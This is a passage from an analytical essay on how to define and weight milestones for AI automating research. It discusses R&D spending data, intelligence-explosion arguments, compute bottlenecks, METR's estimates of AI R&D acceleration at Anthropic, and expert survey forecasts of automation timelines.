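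None of these figures exactly measures a field's weight. NCSES generally assigns each company to the one industry in which it does most of its R&D, so chip design at an internet company may count towards the information sector. The categories also overlap. A drug company's work on an AI model of proteins could count as pharmaceuticals, biotechnology and AI at once, so a forecaster who took weights from all three sources would get a total above 100 percent.

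A larger problem is that most R&D is not research in the everyday sense. In 2023, 6 percent of business R&D was basic research, which seeks new knowledge with no specific use in mind, and 15 percent was applied research, which has a specific practical goal. The other 79 percent was development, which uses existing knowledge to make new or better products. Excluding development greatly reduces the share held by software and other information businesses. They paid for $195 billion of their own R&D, of which only $18 billion was basic or applied research (NCSES). Outside funders added less than $1 billion, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*. The information sector therefore accounted for about 27 percent of all business R&D but only about 12 percent of basic and applied research by businesses.

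In the invented example, a similar cut would reduce software's weight from 20 points to about 8. Rescaling the weights to total 100 would then move the 50 percent mark from 2033 to 2034. That is a small change for such a large disagreement about what research is, though it would be larger if the dates for fields near the threshold were further apart.

Weighting by the value of goods would also change the order of industries. Pharmaceutical companies spent 17.8 percent of their sales on R&D in 2023, and makers of semiconductors and other electronic components spent 25.8 percent, compared with an average of 5.1 percent among companies that did or funded R&D (NCSES). An industry that did 17 percent of these companies' R&D, and spent the same share of its sales on R&D as pharmaceutical companies, would have only about 5 percent of their total sales. Medical research could still have a large weight,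 but only if the forecaster also counted hospitals and other health services that use the drugs.

Business figures leave out the work of universities, government laboratories and non-profit organisations, which give many of their results away. Even national totals depend on what respondents choose to report. In the 2023 survey, some companies removed spending that didn't meet the definition of R&D, which made the national total noticeably lower than the previous year's reports had suggested (NCSES). If software companies did more of this than drug companies, software would count for less even if the research hadn't changed.

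### Milestones based on economic value

The best-known milestone of this type covers work in general, not just research. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition Cotra discusses in Planned Obsolescence. The phrase suggests weighting tasks by their value, but it could also mean that AI is better at more than half of the tasks that have any economic value.

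The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions, because an AI can pass a test based on the number of workers but fail one based on their wages. Suppose a company has 80 cashiers who earn $30,000 each and 20 engineers who earn $150,000 each. An AI that outperforms all the cashiers and none of the engineers can do the work of 80 percent of the staff, but that work accounts for only 44 percent of the wages.

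Cotra describes a dispute over whether Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, met OpenAI's definition. The writer Dean Ball considered it good enough, but Cotra disagreed, partly because it could not do some useful work, such as running a vending machine at a profit. If the definition required AI to do all valuable work, one such failure would be enough to rule the model out. Because it requires only "most", the answer depends on how much valuable work the model cannot do, and OpenAI's wording includes no weights for adding it up.

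Meeting the definition also wouldn't show that AI had automated science. American companies that do or fund R&D employed 23.0 million people in 2023, and only 2.1 million of them, about 9 percent, worked on R&D (NCSES). An AI could do the other 91 percent of jobs at those companies without doing any research. Researchers earn more than average, so those other jobs would make up a smaller share of pay, but research would still be a small part of the economy's work.

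Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a more precise version in his 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. To estimate how quickly AI would go from being useful to being able to replace people in all thinking work, he considered the time between AI that could readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily perform all of them. He thought there was about an even chance that this would take less than three years.

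The weights can determine when AI reaches Davidson's 20 percent mark, since one valuable type of work might be enough. They have no effect on the 100 percent mark, which requires every task, so a trivial task can delay it as much as an important one. If these marks are applied to research in the invented example, AI reaches 20 percent in 2028, when it automates software, and 100 percent in 2050. Ecology, which has 2 percent of the value, accounts for the last five of those 22 years. Davidson's own measure would be less sensitive to ecology's fieldwork because it covers only cognitive tasks, but any thinking that only ecologists could do could still delay the 100 percent date.

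### When automation makes research cheap

Automation changes the prices used to calculate the weights. In the invented example, AI has automated fields worth 51 percent of research by 2033. Suppose the costs of those five fields then fall by 90 percent while the amount of research stays the same. Spending on them falls from 51 units to about 5, while spending on the other five stays at 49, so the automated fields now make up only 9 percent of the total. A forecaster who kept updating the weights would have to say that AI had passed the 50 percent mark and then fallen far below it, although it had lost none of its abilities.

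Something similar has already happened in computing. The Stanford economist Chad Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that his pocket holds about 100 million times as many transistors as it would have in the early 1970s. Yet information technology's share of the economy's value added has stayed below 5 percent since 1985, because prices fell so fast. For the same reason, Jones expects even unlimited software to make the economy only slightly richer.

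Cheaper research can also attract more money. If the cost of a software experiment falls by 90 percent and companies run twenty times as many, they spend twice as much as before. The surge in spending on AI research shows that a field can gain weight while AI takes over more of its tasks. So automation may raise or lower a field's weight, depending on how much more research people want when the price drops.

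Davidson avoided the problem by fixing his weights at their 2020 values. Other forecasters can also choose a base year and keep its weights permanently, much as statisticians use one year's prices to compare output across years. Automated fields then keep the weight they had when people did the work.

Fixed weights, however, go out of date. Manufacturing's share of American business R&D fell from 62 percent in 2018 to 54 percent in 2022, as Gowder calculates for SSTI, because spending in other industries nearly doubled. A forecast with 2018 weights would give too little weight to what companies were researching in 2022, and none to a field that did not exist in 2018. This is acceptable if the question is how much AI can now do of the research that people did in 2020. Current weights are better for showing where research money is going, but they make a confusing milestone.

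### The value of basic science

Critics can also object that economic weights undervalue basic science. Spending shows what basic research costs, but its benefits often arrive decades later, in other fields and in companies that didn't fund it. Basic research made up 15 percent of all American R&D in 2023, more than twice its share of business R&D. The federal government paid for 41 percent of it and business for 35 percent (NSF). A forecaster who used only business figures would therefore leave out much of the research whose value is hardest to see in company accounts.

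Mathematics has a weight of 1 percent in the invented example, so even if AI had automated the whole subject in 2026, the value-weighted total would have risen by only one percentage point. Proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and other famous problems would barely change it. Yet software, AI research and chip design all rely on mathematics, so it seems odd to give them a combined weight 42 times as large.

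Supporters of value weights can answer that this is a fault in spending data, which spillover weights could correct. That is reasonable, but spillover estimates are much less certain than spending figures. The correction may not change the date much either. Moving ten points from clinical medicine to mathematics shifts the 50 percent mark from 2033 to 2031 and leaves the 90 percent mark where it was. Forecasters could also weight fields by returns to research, meaning how much further progress extra effort produces in each field, but this raises separate questions about growth.

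### Activity without progress

Counting inputs and publications could mislead even a forecaster with complete data, because a field might double its spending or its output of papers without learning any more than before. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar argument in their 2025 essay *Could AI Slow Science?* They contrasted the rapid growth in the number of papers with much slower progress, and warned that AI could make the problem worse by helping researchers produce still more papers.

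Some evidence supports their concern. Bazzichi and colleagues report a 2026 study by Hao and others of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that researchers who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't. In the same papers, AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 percent narrowing in the range of topics. One explanation is that AI works best where data are plentiful, so it draws researchers towards subjects that others have already explored. The threefold difference doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output, since productive researchers may also be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is modest, and could be worth accepting for faster discovery if the additional papers are good.

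Other evidence points the opposite way. Hill and Stein, whose 2026 study Bazzichi and colleagues also cite, examined the effects of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research increased on proteins whose structures had been unknown, compared with those whose structures were already known. Here AI supplied the missing data, and researchers moved towards neglected subjects.

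In Bazzichi and colleagues' economic model, more automation can lead to less ambitious research. Companies invent things by combining ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but brings a larger advance when it succeeds. A successful company has a monopoly until a rival replaces its invention. AI makes distant combinations easier, but it also helps rivals, so monopolies end sooner and companies have less time to profit from a large advance. Under certain conditions, companies attempt more radical inventions as automation begins to spread, then turn to smaller, safer ones once it passes a threshold. Knowledge may still grow faster because small inventions arrive more often, or its growth may speed up and then slow down.

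This result is theoretical, but it identifies a real weakness in value-weighted milestones. The automated share of research could rise from 50 to 90 percent while progress slowed. A supporter can reply that the milestone was only meant to show how much of the work AI can do, and that a strict test of automation already excludes AI that produces worse papers than a human researcher. But such a test doesn't establish that the original human research deserved the weight it was given. If a tenth of a field's spending went on studies that nobody needed, an AI that could do those studies equally well would be credited with the full tenth.

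## One field: AI research

AI research made up only 5 percent of American business R&D in 2022, so automating it would hardly have changed a value-weighted total. Some forecasters still define their milestone by AI research alone, because AI can itself do research. Once AI does part of the work in this field, a discovery there can both add researchers and speed up their thinking. A discovery in soil science helps farmers and may give other soil scientists ideas, but it doesn't have either of those effects on the soil science workforce.

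Other technologies also help to improve themselves. For example, engineers design new computer chips with software that runs on the previous chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI could differ in how much of the work it takes over. Better chips speed up only part of chip design, and people do the rest. If AI did all AI research, each improvement would speed up every step towards the next one. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

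The case for a single-field definition has three premises:

1. AI can automate AI research before most other fields.
2. Automating AI research makes AI improve much faster.
3. The AI that results can automate the other fields.

If all three premises are true, the date for AI research largely determines the other dates. In the invented example, AI automates AI research in 2029 and ecology in 2050. Someone who accepts the whole argument should suspect that the 21-year gap is too long. A person who rejects only the third premise can expect extraordinary software by the early 2030s and still expect AI to automate ecology in 2050.

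The main argument for the first premise is that AI researchers work on computers, where they write code, run it and read the results. Chan and colleagues add that many of the results are easy to score, that automation would give a company a large advantage over its rivals, and that AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's.

### Tasks that need judgment

An AI researcher also has to choose which idea to pursue, which strange result to take seriously and when to abandon an expensive experiment. No quick test can score these choices, and AI may still be poor at them after it has taken over the coding.

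Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replies in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI research needs less inspiration than people assume. He thinks the field mostly advances when researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Radically new ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, are rare. He doesn't think AI can produce such ideas yet, but he expects it could improve itself without them, though more slowly.

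Test results support him on the engineering. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of a scientific paper using the paper's code. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. In another test, Anthropic's models have to speed up a program that trains a small language model. They made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But a computer can score both tests, so they provide little evidence about judgment.

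AI's research judgment seems to be improving, but unevenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic compared its models with people on research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the previous year's models. But Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

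Even a limited amount of work that AI can't improve could constrain overall progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training needs 55 percent as much computing power as before, so it becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Improving that process further can never make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI starts helping with the other process too.

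*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements that let a company run more AI labour on the same chips from improvements that let AI do more kinds of task. If research needs every kind of task, the first kind of improvement isn't enough by itself, because extra copies of an AI help little with tasks that none of them can do.

### Computing power for experiments

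Researchers in AI test ideas by training models, which takes many chips. If a company replaced a thousand human researchers with a million AI systems but bought no more chips, each system would have less than a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, because the systems would also need some of the chips to run.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how far better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. They combine research computing power K and intellectual labour L into total research effort F:

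$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ sets the relative importance of the two inputs, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. Suppose the inputs start equal, γ is one half, and labour then increases a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. If σ is 2, research effort increases about 30 times. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and even unlimited labour could only double it.

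Whitfill and Wu estimated σ by looking at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee, and the size of that increase gave an estimate of 2.58. This suggests that labour can readily replace computing power. But the largest models grew over the same period, and so did the computing power needed for any experiment close to their size. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of computing power, their estimate was about zero, which would make extra labour useless without extra experiments.

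Both estimates come from only 27 yearly observations and some rough assumptions. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used to train its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs. The ratio wouldn't affect σ if it had stayed constant, but if it changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

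The two estimates differ because of disagreement over whether researchers can learn what works in large models from experiments on small ones. Chan and colleagues point out that they already can to some extent, and that AI researchers might find better ways to do it. But small experiments may become less informative as the largest models grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements in algorithms have favoured large models. Time may also be a limit, since a training run can take three months or more and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for it to finish.

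Even with a shortage of chips and σ at 0.5, automation would let the company in the example do almost twice as much research as before. The shortage matters much more to someone who expects AI to improve ten or a hundred times as fast.

### From AI research to other fields

Slow physical tests make a science harder for AI to learn, as well as slower to advance. Chan and colleagues explain that AI systems can learn from their own successful attempts in mathematics and coding, but that biology offers far less of this quick feedback. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the "broad" ones that most other work requires. AI could keep speeding up AI research by improving only the narrow ones, and they think this form of acceleration is more likely in the near term.

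Past progress in AI has also depended heavily on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of methods and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. Their result covers only small models and only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But if it holds more widely, better algorithms may not be enough in a field where data are scarce.

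Cotra answers this objection in Planned Obsolescence. She expects automated AI research to produce AIs that need far less data to learn skills such as operating robots, running mines and manufacturing chips. The main task left would be to build enough machines for them.

Her argument concerns AIs that nobody has built, so there is little evidence for or against it. It is also more convincing for some fields than others. An AI that learned from few examples could save chemists years of trial and error, but it couldn't shorten a study of ageing that has to follow the same people for decades.

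### Degrees of automation within AI research

Someone who chooses a single field still has to say how completely AI must automate it. Cotra considers AI research fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow the company's progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent.

Cotra calls the 25 percent figure "pretty arbitrary" and describes three degrees of automation that don't need such a number. AI reaches adequacy when it can make at least some progress without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when progress would speed up if the people left. The invented figures below show how a company might pass through these stages, with its progress given as a percentage of what people and AI achieve together.

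| Stage | Progress without people | Progress without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Cotra's 25 percent test | 76 | 10 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 5 |

The two figures in a row don't have to add up to 100, because people and AI make each other more productive. Cotra gives the example of farming, which would probably lose well over 90 percent of its output without machines, but would lose all of it without people. Farm machinery is therefore nearly indispensable but falls short of adequacy.

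Adequacy is hard to observe because no company would hand its research over to AIs that could barely manage it. Cotra thought AI had probably not reached adequacy in AI research, but she wouldn't have been "totally shocked" to learn that it had.

AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a milestone called Automated Coder. AI reaches it when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. In Cotra's terms, this is parity for coding alone. A company could have an Automated Coder while people still chose every experiment.

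A third milestone comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, METR's Thomas Kwa defines automation by f, the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI does those tasks almost instantly, people can concentrate on the others, and research labour becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive, which is 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. In Kwa's model, f approaches 100 percent but never reaches it, so he needs a lower figure as a milestone.

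Progress in Kwa's model doesn't speed up a hundredfold, because it also depends on computing power C:

$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

R is research output, L is human labour, and the exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power each contribute. Kwa's assumptions put α between roughly 0.1 and 0.35. With the same staff and chips, 99 percent automation would therefore raise output to only about 1.6 to 5 times its level without automation. Kwa forecasts a much larger increase because he expects the supply of chips to keep growing.

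A company could pass METR's 99 percent mark without reaching even adequacy. In Kwa's model, people do only the tasks that AI can't, and doing more of one task can't make up for leaving another undone. If those people left, nobody would do the last 1 percent and progress would stop. AI that could do every task badly would reach adequacy, even if the company still preferred people for most of the work.

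Companies' own thresholds are hard to apply too. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated R&D. METR, which had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other internal data, judged that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed this threshold already (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

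### A list of sixty tasks

A figure such as 99 percent means little without a list of tasks. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, an American database that describes about 1,000 jobs, but its tasks for computer scientists are too vague for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a more detailed list for AI companies, with over sixty tasks in six categories. One category, running things, includes watching a training run and rescuing it when something goes wrong.

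Epoch AI's researchers rated from 0 to 5 how far AI had automated each task. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 3 that it does large parts of the task under close direction, and a 5 that it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective. Averaging them could also mislead people. If 54 of 60 tasks scored 5 and the other six scored 2, the average would be 4.7, although people would still be doing most of the work on those six.

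Nobody knows which of the tasks AI must automate before progress speeds up sharply. Some may not matter, since AIs that share information directly might never need to write memos about their results. AI might also do research in ways that don't resemble human work, which a list of human tasks would miss.

The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. This makes the list more informative, but the number of tasks then depends partly on their expectations about AI. Someone with different expectations could draw up a different list and get a different percentage for the same AI.

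### Faster staff and faster progress

Staff at AI companies report that AI makes them much faster. AI Futures cites Anthropic surveys in which the typical speed-up in coding was 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the first is a median among particularly heavy users and the second is a geometric mean.

Both figures are probably too high. AI Futures suspects that Anthropic's employees overestimate the benefit, although a constant bias couldn't explain the increase. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, put the true speed-up at about 2 times. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. METR (2026) also criticised the sample size and question wording of a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and cited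 earlier research in which people answered such questions inaccurately.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor than it speeds up coding. If coding takes up half of a researcher's week and becomes four times as fast, the week's work takes 62.5 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.6. The amount of code written can also overstate the speed-up. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa argued that this implied a speed-up of more than 2 for individual researchers. One reply to his post was that people may be testing more product ideas, now that each takes less work, without finding good ones any more often.

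Cunningham and colleagues used the survey figure of 4 to test a stronger claim, that AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating in this way, they calculate, each extra point would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. That would have meant a more than ninefold speed-up over the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained after February 2025. A fourfold speed-up over those points equals only 9 percent per point, and they consider fourfold very likely to be an overestimate. They add that the benefit of each point is probably rising, so AI could still cross the threshold.

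METR has tried to measure the pace of progress more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

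Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the results may not apply to messier work.

A change in training methods could also explain the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began training its models to reason step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's only such doubling came in late 2025, possibly because the company adopted the same kind of training later. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI assistance probably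 contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so the two accounts differ mainly over what has kept progress fast since then.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies track how well their models predict text after pretraining. The measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the text that actually comes next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for each correct piece of text.

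Cotra analysed the figures with colleagues at METR. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

AI speeding up AI research could have produced this pattern, but so could human work. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it solved the problem, could apply the accumulated research and unused computing power at once. The timing gives this explanation some support, because a model released in February 2026 came largely from research done in 2025, when AI assistance was weaker. It is less clear that a backlog can explain all of the later fall.

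The measurements may also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could have distorted the earlier slope, and therefore the ratio, but it can't by itself explain a sharp fall that began in 2026.

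AI as a whole did not start improving seven times as fast either. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. So AI could improve quickly in 2024 and 2025 while the loss hardly moved. In 2026 the loss fell sharply, but two broader capability indices showed no matching break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

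The evidence for the second premise therefore supports a moderate speed-up more than a dramatic one. METR's estimate of about 2 times at Anthropic is better evidence than the sevenfold change in OpenAI's loss, because it covers more of what AI can do and comes with a direct attempt to separate AI's contribution from other causes. But companies have been adding chips throughout this period, so we can't tell from their experience how much faster AI would improve if the number of AI researchers grew a thousandfold and the supply of chips did not.

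Cunningham and colleagues suggest ways to find out. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, although this would be expensive. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Companies could also publish how much they spend on running AI for research; Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this.

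## What published forecasts show about the difference

In the invented example, AI automates AI research 21 years before ecology. Published forecasts give some idea of how large people who study AI expect such gaps to be, although the forecasts are mostly for tasks and occupations rather than fields of research. The most useful forecasts are those where the same people gave dates for two milestones, because the difference can't then come from one group being more optimistic than another.

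### Every task and every occupation

A research group in Berkeley surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and explains its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants who had recently published at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,714 of them answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), while a question about full automation of labor received 774 answers. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents had to judge what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

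According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the two questions went to different people, so nobody gave both dates. But the survey assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have been about equally optimistic.

The group asked about tasks gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do all of them by 2047, while the group asked about occupations gave 2116 for the same chance. In 2022, the dates were 2060 and 2164. The later dates for occupations are strange because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks.

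Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50 percent. A date calculated this way can move later when the most sceptical respondents become more sceptical, even though the middle respondent's date stays the same.

The dates for a 10 percent chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037, but the gap was almost the same in proportion. Counting from 2023, the group asked about occupations expected to wait 3.5 times as long for a 10 percent chance (14 years against 4) and 3.9 times as long for a 50 percent chance (93 years against 24). Asking about occupations seems to have multiplied the wait by a similar factor at both points. If people had thought that jobs required one extra invention, such as a better robot hand, they might have added a similar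 number of years at both points instead.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. People may have thought that occupations involve more physical work than tasks do, or they may have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The second group also answered other questions first, giving dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then naming an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines would take over.

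The most common answers to that warm-up were occupations in computing and mathematics (91 people) and in the life, physical and social sciences (77), followed by healthcare (56). Many respondents therefore had a scientist or a programmer in mind when they gave their date for all occupations. Someone asked only about "every task" may picture ordinary office work and never think about the hardest case.

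Answers about individual tasks suggest that people overlook hard cases. Respondents expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or about 2050. That is three years after their date for every task, even though AI can't do every task before it can do this one. Perhaps some respondents didn't count solving such problems as a task for human workers, since hardly anyone has solved one.

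The same survey included something close to a single-field milestone: AI being able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper. Respondents expected this in 19 years, or about 2042. That is five years before their date for HLMI and 74 years before their date for full automation of labor, either of which could stand for automating "everything".

The 2023 survey of researchers used the words "every task" for the earlier milestone, so the 69-year gap doesn't measure how much later "all" comes than "most". Sarma and colleagues call the gap a framing effect, but they also describe the earlier milestone as AI that can "carry out most human professions". That description would make the survey a comparison between most jobs and all jobs, and the gap would be easier to understand.

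How the question was asked had a large effect even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents were given probabilities and chose years, and they put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away. The other half were given years and chose probabilities, and they put it 34 years away.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers for the two definitions into a 20 percent chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. Individual views varied much more than this suggests, since the middle half of the experts gave anything from 1 to 60 percent for 2048. Combining the answers is sensible if both definitions describe the same event and the gap comes only from wording, but it hides any real difference between them.

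### Ninety percent of tasks or ninety-nine

A smaller survey from 2018 is a better test of how the definition affects the forecast, because the same people gave every date and only the percentage of tasks changed. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete replies. They asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50, 90 and 99 percent of the tasks that people were then paid to do, at least as well as a typical person.

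The median answers were 10 years for half of all tasks, 25 years for 90 percent and 50 years for 99 percent, which correspond to 2028, 2043 and 2068. Going from half to 90 percent added 15 years, and going from 90 to 99 percent added another 25. The pattern was similar for other probabilities. When asked for a 90 percent chance, respondents answered 50 years for 90 percent of tasks and 99 years for 99 percent.

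More respondents also expected the milestone never to arrive under the stricter definition. Six gave answers that amounted to "never" for 90 percent of tasks, and 15 did so for 99 percent. Nine more such answers among 164 people hardly change a median, but they would change an average. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left the "never" answers out of their averages, which were 65 years for 90 percent and 78 for 99 percent. The gap between the two definitions is 13 years by these averages and 25 years by the medians.

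Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about one broadly capable system instead of a collection of narrow ones. The median forecast for 90 percent of tasks rose from 25 years to 32.5. The median for 99 percent did not change, perhaps because respondents thought that only a very general system could do nearly everything.

Respondents saw the percentages in ascending order, which helped them give consistent answers but may also have encouraged them to space out their dates. The milestones also covered all paid work, most of which is not research. A person who expected one kind of task to be especially hard to automate could give 2068 for 99 percent and a much later date for the last one percent.

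### Every non-physical occupation

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026, its organisers asked about a version of artificial general intelligence that would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, but only on 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It could cost up to five times as much as human labour.

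According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts gave a median 80 percent chance of reaching this milestone before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens by then. Superforecasters gave the same chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that the milestone is reached this century, which makes the milestone look closer than the experts' answers imply. Half of 80 percent is 40 percent, so an expert with these views would give only a 40 percent chance of reaching it by 2050. The experts also gave a 75 percent chance by 2065, on the same assumption. By a rough estimate, a forecaster who held all these median views would put the overall chance at 50 percent by about 2057.

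Panelists also had to forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such AI existed, which might be some time after it first existed. The definition is not entirely consistent either, because a footnote to the results describes AI that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a harder test than beating a professional at the 90th percentile.

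A dispute about an earlier LEAP question shows that such details matter. Panelists had forecast what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality. The average forecast was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the report after a critic objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. The two numbers could be very different. If everyone were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, the chance that most of the panel would choose it would be zero.

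### From AI research to all cognitive work

The AI Futures Project forecasts both Automated Coder, its milestone for coding at the leading AI company, and the much broader Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In January 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of early 2032 for Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, a gap of three years. By April, he had moved his Automated Coder median to mid-2030. Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding AI had improved faster than the group expected. The group's TED-AI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), so the gap hardly changed.

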